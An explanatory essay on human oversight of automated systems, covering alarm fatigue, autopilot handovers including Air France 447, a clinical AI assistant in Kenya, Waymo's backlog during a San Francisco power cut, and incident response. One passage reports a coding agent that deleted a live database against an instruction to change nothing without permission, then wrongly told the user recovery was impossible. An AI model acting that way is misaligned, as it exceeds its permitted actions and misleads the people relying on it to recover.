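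After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, some with the assistant and others without it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about 26 percent less time. Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were right about 88 percent of the time, the assistant alone 93 percent and students with the assistant 94 percent. Students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

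Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They accepted some that reviewers without it avoided, but gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from these errors. Accuracy improved most for requirements whose evidence was scattered through a file of about 55 pages. In such work, checking a proposed answer is much quicker than finding one, which may be why people improved on the assistant's results even though it was the stronger partner.

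There is less evidence on serious errors, because only 11 of the reviews involved defects that should have stopped a judgment. The number that students correctly rejected rose from eight to nine, or from 73 to 82 percent. The students had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice what court staff usually have. Under a four-minute limit, staff might gain more from the assistant, or they might stop opening the citations.

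### What people can add to a stronger machine

As machines improve, a person's disagreement becomes weaker evidence that the machine is wrong. For example, a person might get 80 percent of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, with errors that are independent of the machine's.

| Machine's accuracy | Cases where only the person is right | Cases where only the machine is right | Person's share of disagreements won |
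|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 90% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The person should usually trust their own view over that of a machine that is right 70 percent of the time. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, a person who overrode it at every disagreement would correct eight errors and introduce 198, though those eight could include the fatal ones. A reviewer can still be useful, but needs a better reason to intervene than a different first impression.

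Amin and colleagues conclude that if machines keep improving and people do not learn to use them better, machines will eventually decide more accurately alone than with people. This may already be true in parts of medicine. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' synopsis of an article in the medical journal JAMA, raises the possibility that a doctor's supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. This seriously challenges the common assumption that adding a human reviewer always makes a system safer.

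The comparison also depends on what information each partner has. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did better when they had the patient's history. A nurse may know that a patient swallowed only half a tablet, and a dispatcher may have just heard that a bridge is flooding. However skilled a machine is, it can't use facts it hasn't been given. In Amin and colleagues' model, the share of the machine's evidence that people already have stays roughly constant as the machine gets better at using the same sources, but changes when it gains access to new sources, such as a camera or a sensor.

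Much of what people know is private only because nobody has recorded it. If the nurse can tell the machine about the half tablet, the machine can use that fact, and the nurse contributes by supplying information instead of approving the answer. Asking users "What do you know that isn't in the record?" may therefore be more useful than asking "Do you agree?" The machine could also ask for the reason behind an override, so that a new fact counts for more than a vague doubt. But a vague doubt should still prompt a second look where the harm would be severe, since Levitt could not have proved that the dose was wrong.

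Moehring suggests training AI to focus on information that people are not already using, even if this makes it less accurate alone. *ComplLLM* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, training them to point out signals in a text that decision-makers have not used. Such a machine might tell a radiologist about a faint line near the edge of an image but not the obvious shadow in the middle. It would be a poor replacement for the radiologist, and a benchmark that tested it alone would underrate it.

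*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that complementarity matters more as evidence of how reliable an AI-supported process is than as a score. This view suits work where failure can be grave, because a pair that is one point more accurate on average may still miss the worst cases. It also allows for judgements that have no single correct answer. For example, whether a frail patient should have a painful operation depends partly on what the patient wants, which the patient may not have decided before being asked.

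## Signalling trouble and handing over control

An autopilot that reaches its limits hands over an aircraft that is still moving, often to pilots who have had no reason to touch the controls for an hour. It can't wait for an answer, as software can when it defers an X-ray to a radiologist. How well the pilots cope depends a good deal on what they could learn from the autopilot beforehand.

### How silent compensation ends

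Klein and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that collects ice on one wing. The iced wing produces less lift, so the aircraft tends to roll towards it, and the autopilot corrects the roll. The trouble might then develop like this, with invented numbers:

1. Ice forms on the left wing. The autopilot keeps the wings level by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that control roll, by one degree.
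2. The ice thickens, and the autopilot adds another degree every two minutes. The aircraft flies straight, so the pilots feel nothing unusual.
3. After 20 minutes the autopilot reaches its limit of ten degrees and disconnects.
4. The aircraft rolls left. A pilot has to supply ten degrees of correction at once, without knowing why the aircraft needs it.

A pilot who took over after six minutes would have needed only three degrees and had 14 minutes to find the cause. The eventual handover is worse when the autopilot masks the effects of the ice more completely. For *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 airline pilots. One wrote that most pilots struggle to catch up when the automation goes wrong because they have stopped following the flight closely.

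Klein and colleagues want automation to signal when it is having difficulty, taking extreme action or nearing the end of its range. A display would therefore have to show both the result and how hard the machine is working to achieve it, for instance "holding level with 6° of right aileron, increasing".

Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold instead. An alarm at eight degrees gives the crew in the example four minutes' warning, but only 48 seconds if the ice builds five times as fast. On a rough day the autopilot may briefly pass eight degrees every few minutes with no ice, and the crew will learn to ignore the alarm.

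An alarm based on the time left would do better:

time left = (limit − average recent correction) ÷ rate of increase

The alarm could sound whenever less than five minutes remained, however fast the ice was building. But the software has to average its readings over a minute or so to smooth out gusts, which delays the warning when ice builds quickly. Basing the alarm on the time remaining can reduce false and late alarms, but designers can't eliminate both.

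### Air France flight 447

On 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, published its final report in July 2012. The fault that started the accident appeared within seconds, rather than building up slowly while the autopilot corrected for it, as ice on a wing would. The case is therefore mainly evidence about the crew's takeover from the autopilot.

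The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 a.m. UTC, as the aircraft was entering a belt of tropical storms. He had chosen as his relief the copilot who was flying, the less experienced of the two. He never said so in front of both copilots, and he left no instructions for the storms. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings no longer agreed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The pilot flying said, "I have the controls".

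He took over at once, but he pulled the nose up abruptly and much too far for the thin air at 35,000 feet. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The pilot lowered the nose, but not enough. At 2:10:51 a stall warning began, and it sounded for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up, but only lowering it could have prevented the stall.

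The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up. The copilots told him they had lost control and "tried everything". None of the three identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

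The flight computers had detected that the speeds disagreed but displayed no message about it. The crew saw only the consequences: the autopilot and automatic thrust were off, and the controls had switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented a stall. The messages replaced one another quickly. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilot fear he was flying too fast.

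The warnings added to the confusion. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, and the BEA could not rule out that the crew never identified the stall warning through the noise. The software also discarded readings from the stall sensors whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst and started again when the pilot lowered the nose. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning.

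Some of the automation kept compensating after the pilot took over. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot holding altitude while losing speed has to pull back harder and harder, and can feel the stall coming. In the A330's backup mode, the software adjusts the stabiliser at the tail so that the pilot doesn't have to pull harder. It moved the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute. The BEA thought that the absence of this increasing force could have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognise the approaching stall.

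Besides the design, the BEA listed the pilot's inappropriate control inputs among the causes, and it found that neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Other crews that lost their airspeed readings in cruise had flown on safely, but they had not applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either, and almost all who heard the stall warning had thought it irrelevant. The BEA concluded that other crews might well have failed to react to the first, brief warning too.

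### Why people stop believing alarms

Those crews had some reason to doubt the stall warning, because turbulence at cruising altitude can set it off briefly when the aircraft is in no real danger. Alarms for rare events often have this problem of false warnings, even when the detector is good.

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 cases, and 1 percent of them involve real trouble. It detects 95 percent of those cases and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the rest.

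| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No trouble | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

If a monitor checks 10,000 cases, catches 95 of the 100 that involve trouble, and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the rest, only 95 of its 590 alarms are real, or about one in six. Catching all 100 would raise that share only to 17 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent would raise it to about half. If trouble occurred in only one case in 1,000, about one in 54 of the original monitor's alarms would be real.

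An alarm that is false five times out of six may still be worth having. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, staff spend about 12 minutes for every real problem they find, which is little time if the problem is a fatal dose. But someone who dismisses every alarm unread will usually be right, and each harmless dismissal makes the next one easier.

Real monitors can do worse. In a 2014 study of intensive-care alarms at UCSF, where Garcia received his overdose, Barbara Drew and colleagues checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89 percent were false. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026), Clej, Fizedean and colleagues surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and found that alert fatigue was the factor most strongly associated with an intention to override AI alerts. The survey recorded intentions rather than actual overrides, and because it took place at a single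 time, it can't establish that fatigue caused those intentions. Nurses who already distrust the software may find its alerts more tiring.

### When to interrupt

A machine that tries to say less needs some way to decide what is worth saying. A simple rule is to interrupt if

chance that the partner does not know × loss from not knowing > cost of interrupting.

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes STEAM, a system for coordinating teams of software agents, such as simulated helicopter pilots. Its agents work towards joint persistent goals, so they have a duty to tell one another when a goal has ended. Tambe found that announcing every ending took a lot of communication, which could also be risky in hostile territory.

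STEAM compares the value to the team of speaking and staying silent. Let *B* be the benefit of ending a step together, *C* the cost of a message, *τ* the chance that teammates do not already know the step is over, and *M* the penalty if they carry on without knowing. Speaking is worth *B* − *C*, and silence is worth *B* − *τM*. The agent should therefore speak when

*τM* > *C*.

In clear weather the simulated pilots did not announce passing a waypoint, because everyone could see it and a misunderstanding would do little harm. They did report enemy tanks on the route. Their teammates had probably seen the tanks too, but the harm would be great if they hadn't.

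Tambe extended the rule to agents that are unsure whether anything is wrong. If *δ* is the chance that the trouble is real and *N* is the cost of a false report, the agent speaks when

*δτM* > *C* + (1 − *δ*)*N*.

How sure the autopilot should be before it reports the iced wing depends on the situation. We can assume a 90 percent chance that the crew doesn't know about the ice and a loss of 100 units if they find out too late. In quiet cruise, a message might do 1 unit of harm and a false one 2 more, so the autopilot should speak if it is at least 3 percent sure that there is ice. On a busy approach, where those figures might be 30 and 20, it should wait until it is 45 percent sure. But ice is more dangerous near the ground, and if the loss is three times as large, the threshold drops to 17 percent.

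STEAM can also send a weaker message that reports a possible threat without telling the team to stop. A mistaken report of this kind does little harm. The autopilot could report "possible ice on left wing" long before it had enough evidence to justify an alarm.

Eric Horvitz's research on mixed-initiative software, in which either the person or the program can take the next step, uses similar reasoning. His 1999 program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked, or went ahead. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper by Horvitz and colleagues from the same year, deals with uncertainty about how busy the person is:

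expected cost of an alert = sum over attention states of (chance of that state × cost of the alert in it)

A nurse might be 70 percent likely to be doing paperwork and 30 percent likely to be measuring a drug. If a pop-up would do 1 unit of harm during paperwork and 20 units during drug measurement, its expected harm is 6.7 units. A small light at the edge of the screen might do 0.2 units of harm during paperwork and 1 unit during drug measurement, for an expected harm of 0.44 units. The software can therefore use the light for information that doesn't justify a pop-up.

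The probabilities and costs are hard to estimate. STEAM used only low, medium and high values for the probabilities, and its programmers had to supply the costs. It also assumed that teammates in the same place could see the same things. The copilots on flight 447 sat side by side, yet neither could easily see how the other was moving his control stick. An agent that relied on STEAM's assumption would have judged a warning about the nose-up inputs unnecessary.

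*Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of research on phone alerts, describes an early tool by Horvitz and colleagues that used a person's calendar and current activity to estimate how disruptive a phone call would be. The survey also reports that some people find interruptions more disruptive than others do. A calendar helps little in an emergency, and a person who is silent may be handling the problem or overwhelmed by it. Designers can still ask experienced staff beforehand which events they would always want to hear about, and set the machine to alert people more readily when the harm would be irreversible.

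### A clinical assistant that interrupts by severity

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tried this approach with an assistant called AI Consult. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. The first version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, so it could help only clinicians who thought to use it.

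Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a second version that runs in the background. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks the notes so far. A green tick means it found no concern. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a safety problem. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can still overrule it.

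Much of the design work concerned timing. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions showed nothing when the check found no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green tick to end that wait. In one test version, closing a red alert triggered a new check of half-typed notes, which could produce another red alert.

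Penda randomly gave half its clinicians at 15 clinics access to the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. In the end, 57 clinicians had access and 49 did not. The study's reported total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
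|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could be due to chance. In the main period, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14.

At the start, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits. The rate was similar among colleagues for whom the software ran without showing its alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. Some had arrived too late because the system was slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had moved on. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how their record compared with their peers'. The share of visits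 with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20 percent, against 40 percent in the group that saw no alerts. The benefit therefore came from the software and the management effort together.

False alarms were also less of a problem for Penda than for an airline, because errors were more common. In the study, about a third of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error. If trouble were that common, the monitor in the earlier example would be right in about nine alarms out of ten.

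The findings warrant caution, partly because OpenAI funded the study and several of its staff were authors. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only fairly well on whether it contained an error. The physicians also judged written records, so a tool that prompts fuller notes may make care look better than it was. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they weren't feeling better.

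*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with a range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

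Forcing someone to acknowledge an alert evidently does not ensure that they will act on it. Doctors in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the reviewers thought that 716 of these responses were not clinically justified.

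Pressing clinicians to obey would be risky too. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined 1,469 responses from the earlier, on-request version. They judged 115 potentially harmful, and 67 of those appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. Rewarding clinicians for leaving fewer red alerts unresolved may also encourage them to accept bad ones.

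Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Cases like this are the main reason to want such a tool, but they are too rare for a trial of this size to measure. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths.

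### What to pass on at a handover

When a machine does have to give up control, the person taking over needs to know the current state, the trend, what has already been tried, what is uncertain and how much time is left. Flight 447 had two critical handovers in under two minutes, first from the autopilot to the copilots and then from the copilots to the captain. With hindsight, useful messages might have been:

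| | Autopilot to copilots | Copilots to captain |
|---|---|---|
| State | Airspeed readings disagree; autopilot, automatic thrust and stall protection are off | Nose 15° up, falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| Trend | Flight was level and steady until now | Climbed to 38,000 feet, then began to fall |
| Tried | Nothing yet | Full thrust with the nose up; no effect |
| Uncertain | Which speed reading is right | Whether to believe the speeds or the stall warning |
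| Time left | Plenty, if pitch stays steady and thrust returns to its cruise setting | About three minutes |

The aircraft's computers had most of the information needed for the first message. The second message was much harder to give, because the copilots didn't understand what had happened and the captain had little time to question them. A machine could help by keeping a short running summary for a newcomer to read, such as the last few changes of height, speed and control position.

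Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves but signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 90 metres. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something else. They were quicker if the situation was urgent or they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

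Average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety limit because drivers vary widely. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over from automated driving without an emergency or time pressure, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 120 km/h, the slowest driver would have travelled more than 850 metres before taking over.

A fast takeover may also be a bad one. The pilot of flight 447 took control quickly but flew badly. In a 2013 simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers who had five seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner than those who had seven, but generally less well. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

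Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia combined 51 experiments on drivers taking over from automation in 2022. Drivers took over less well if they had been doing something else, especially a task that made the same demands as driving. There was weak evidence that shorter warnings made takeovers worse. Extra information in the takeover request made no measurable difference, which casts some doubt on the advice to pass on five kinds of information. The most likely explanation is that nobody can absorb much in a few seconds, so most of the information has to be displayed before the request. Nearly all research of this kind uses simulators and drivers who expect a takeover, so people who have gone months without one would probably do worse.

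Designers can make the takeover less abrupt by having the machine keep basic control while the person works out what is happening. For example, a car can slow down in its lane. An aircraft that has lost its airspeed readings can still hold a steady pitch and thrust, because neither requires knowing the speed.

Language-model agents usually leave people more time than this, but they can hand back work in a dangerous state. If an agent moving 10,000 patient records to a new database stops after 6,200, a doctor who opens the wrong database may miss an allergy. The agent should report which records it has moved, which attempts failed and which database staff should use. Keeping the old database in use until every record has been moved and checked would be safer still, because any interruption would leave one complete copy.

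## Coping with events the designers did not foresee

A machine can hand work over only if someone is free to take it. Flight 447 had two pilots in the cockpit to take over when its one autopilot disconnected. If only a few people stand by for hundreds of machines, there will be too few of them when many machines need help at once, and in an open environment that will eventually happen.

Designers cannot list every situation in advance. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether a traffic light works, can combine in 1,048,576 ways. A team that tested one combination a minute would need about two years, and a 21st condition would double that. The conditions also affect one another, as *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out, so testing them separately isn't enough. Any list would also leave out conditions that nobody thought of.

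A general rule such as "if unsure, stop and ask" covers situations that nobody listed. It makes good sense for one driverless car at one junction, but stopping is unsafe when others need the road, and the car gets no help if nobody answers.

### What happens at the limit

Brittleness is hard to see in normal operation. Two ambulance dispatch systems might each handle 100 calls an hour. At 110 calls, one falls ten calls behind and lists those ten for the staff, while the other crashes and loses all 110. A year of normal traffic would not reveal this difference, but people could die because of it when calls surge.

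Graceful extensibility, which Woods calls the opposite of brittleness, is a system's ability to stretch its capacity when surprises push it to its limits. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) distinguishes it from rebound and robustness, which people also call resilience. A hospital that reopens the day after a flood has rebounded, and one with a flood wall is robust against floods no higher than the wall. If water comes over the wall and the staff move patients upstairs and borrow beds from a neighbouring hospital, they show graceful extensibility.

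The theory starts from two assumptions, that resources are finite and that change never stops. It applies to any unit that can adapt, whether a person, a machine, a team or a company. The main argument runs as follows:

1. Every unit can adapt only so far, so some events will exceed what it can handle.
2. As demands grow, the unit uses up its remaining room to respond, which Woods calls its capacity for manoeuvre. At saturation it has none left, and each new demand puts it further behind.
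3. No unit can hold enough in reserve to rule this out. It needs neighbours that notice its difficulty and lend capacity in time.
4. Neighbours have goals and pressures of their own, so they may hold back or even add to the load.
5. Units usually misjudge how well they would cope, so they have to keep checking.

Parts of Woods's argument are almost impossible to refute. In a lecture abstract published by the IEEE Control Systems Society, he states that any system needs the ability to cope with unforeseen events to survive in the long run. If a system without this ability survives, a defender of the claim can always reply that it has not yet faced such an event.

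The third step is easier to test. If two systems have the same normal capacity, the one that can borrow help early should decline more gradually in a surge. Researchers would have to measure each system's remaining capacity before the surge, because otherwise they could explain any result afterwards. So far they have mostly looked for the theory's patterns in past failures. Railway researchers compared the theory with the case of the Fyra, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels that its operators withdrew in January 2013 after less than six weeks. They found 21 of the 24 patterns. One of the missing three was capacity for manoeuvre, which they said nobody could yet measure.

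That is weak support, since they chose a known failure and had no successful project to compare it with. But the case illustrates the third step. The operators had cancelled the older train service when the Fyra started, so they had no backup when winter damage and repeated faults took the new trains out of use.

Remaining capacity is easier to measure when helpers answer requests from a queue, as with driverless taxis, because a manager can count the free helpers and the requests waiting.

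### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company also admits that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog, which added to the congestion.

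In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars coped well for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Over the whole period its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and in more than 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stops, not cars.

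Waymo's cars added to the work of San Francisco's emergency services on a day when the city received about 40 percent more emergency calls than average. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third.

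City agencies identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. They caution that their records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking new passengers, which did not move the cars that were already stuck.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Woods and Matthieu Branlat described this pattern in 2011, listing reliance on outdated behaviour among the basic ways adaptive systems fail. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025. SFMTA reports that dispatchers made five hotline calls that day, lasting 38 minutes in all, without an effective response, and that Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

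### Calls for help that share a cause

A company that plans its staffing from the average number of requests assumes that cars get into trouble independently. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). They respond to requests from the cars but do not watch the cars continuously. Outsiders cannot tell how much spare capacity this leaves, because Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*).

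A hypothetical fleet of 800 cars and ten remote workers shows why the assumption is dangerous. A worker takes one minute to answer each request. On a normal day, each car drives for four hours between requests, so the fleet makes about 3.3 requests a minute. If requests arrive independently, more than ten cars will need help at once during only about one minute in 1,400.

A power cut makes every car ask more often. Once all ten workers are constantly busy, the average wait settles at

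wait = (number of cars ÷ answers per minute) − driving time between requests.

| Driving time between requests | Average wait, including the answer | Cars waiting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 240 minutes | 1 minute | 3 |
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 200 |
| 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 400 |
| 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 600 |

The workers reach their limit when each car sends a request about once every 80 minutes. Requests can almost triple with little visible effect, but if they quadruple, a quarter of the fleet ends up waiting. Waymo has not disclosed how long its cars blocked traffic, so the table shows how a backlog forms, not how large the real one was.

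The real situation was worse than the formula suggests because stuck cars slow the traffic around them, which can cause more cars to stop. The same surge also slowed the hotline, so the backup failed for the same reason as the system it was meant to support.

Twenty workers could just about keep up if each car asked a question every 40 minutes, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of questions. It can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to need less help, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. One human decision can then replace hundreds, but a mistake would affect hundreds of cars. Even a wrong answer to a single car can do harm. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of an incident in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after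 a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings says regulators should ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Backup staff would help only if the cars could still reach them, and an earthquake could bring down the phone network the cars use to contact them.

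The region marker makes the fleet more robust to power cuts but does not help with other unforeseen events. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they have no set response for as the service spreads to 15 US cities. Human drivers get stuck in floods too, and pausing may well have been the right decision.

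A rule based on remaining capacity would cover more kinds of event, because managers could apply it without knowing the cause. In the invented fleet, they could withdraw 300 cars as soon as requests reached one per car per hour. The other 500 would send about eight requests a minute, which ten workers can answer. The managers would have to act early, while the cars could still move and someone was free to guide them, so they would sometimes strand passengers when no surge followed.

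### Recruiting help

Bringing more people into a crisis takes work, which the example of the invented fleet leaves out. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* criticises most models of automation for assuming one person and one machine, when real emergencies involve teams working with many machines. Field studies in hospitals, control rooms and the military show that people step in and out of one another's roles as needed, sometimes without specific training. The paper therefore favours systems in which people and machines can rearrange their own work. Such systems would handle surprises better than a fixed plan, but they also make it harder to know who is responsible for what.

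Software companies are a good place to study how people cope with unforeseen events, because their services fail often and the engineers' messages leave a detailed record. *The Secret Lives of SREs* describes Laura Maguire's dissertation, for which she examined 62 incidents at four organisations. SREs, or site reliability engineers, keep online services running. Her talk slides, *How Many Is Too Much?*, define the costs of coordination as the extra mental effort, load and delay of taking part in joint activity.

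She writes that nobody fully understands a complex system, so an unusual failure calls for several people with different knowledge, but each added person makes the response harder to coordinate. Allspaw (2021) lists questions that responders seeking help must answer while the failure is still spreading: what expertise they lack, who has it, how to reach that person, and what the person needs to know on arrival.

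In one outage, engineers proposed eight explanations in less than seven minutes and ruled out five. Anyone who joined later needed to know which five, so as not to waste time on them. If six people arrive one at a time and each needs a five-minute briefing, the expert who briefs them loses half an hour. Engineers sometimes escape to a private chat to concentrate, which helps them think but leaves everyone else uninformed.

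The usual remedy is to appoint an incident commander, who assigns the work and keeps an overall picture of what is happening. As the pace rises, the commander can become a bottleneck, because following the technical problem and directing people both demand full attention. Maguire concludes that incident command should be "A role, not THE role". In the responses she studied, people also took the initiative, shared updates and filled in for the commander when necessary. Her cases show how engineers coped but can't establish how much faster a different structure would have made the response.

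Maguire also found that tools can add to the work. Engineers have to choose a tool, test it, gain access to it, recalibrate it and work around its faults, often without being able to see what it is doing.

Language-model agents could remove some of these burdens, for example by keeping a running list of explanations and the evidence against each one. There is less evidence about how well they handle the outage itself. In 2025 Saurabh Jha and colleagues published ITBench, a set of simulated operations problems, and agents resolved only 13.8 percent of its site reliability scenarios. Models have improved so much since then that the score is a poor guide to current ones. Even a higher score would not show how an agent affects people working together on the same failure.

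A case from July 2025 shows how an agent can make recovery harder. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

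That separation addresses the deletion but not the false advice afterwards, when Lemkin was relying on the agent that had caused the damage to help him. If he had believed the advice, he would have lost data that was still recoverable. During an incident, people should be able to check their recovery options without going through the agent, for instance in a list of restore points taken directly from the backup system.

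### Whether people stay able to help

Neighbours can lend only the capacity they still have, and people may lose skills when a machine usually does the work for them. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this risk at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at procedures that doctors did without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

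Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The drop of six percentage points was unlikely to be due to chance, though its plausible size ranged from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It could matter to patients. In a large American study from 2014, Douglas Corley and colleagues found that each additional point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3 percent lower risk that the patient would later develop colorectal cancer.

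Because the Polish study was observational, patients examined without the AI in the second period may have differed from earlier patients in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Doctors used the AI in another 734 procedures and found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those patients, which is lower than their earlier unaided rate. Randomised trials generally find that such AI raises detection, so something else had probably changed as well. The total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried.

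Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the ability but searched less actively because they had got used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth on the screen. That habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors to periods with and without AI and checking whether their detection recovers.

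Research on pilots suggests some skills last longer than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental work, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to fade, but if the mental ones fade faster, an hour of flying by hand in good weather is poor preparation for an emergency.

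### Skills worth losing

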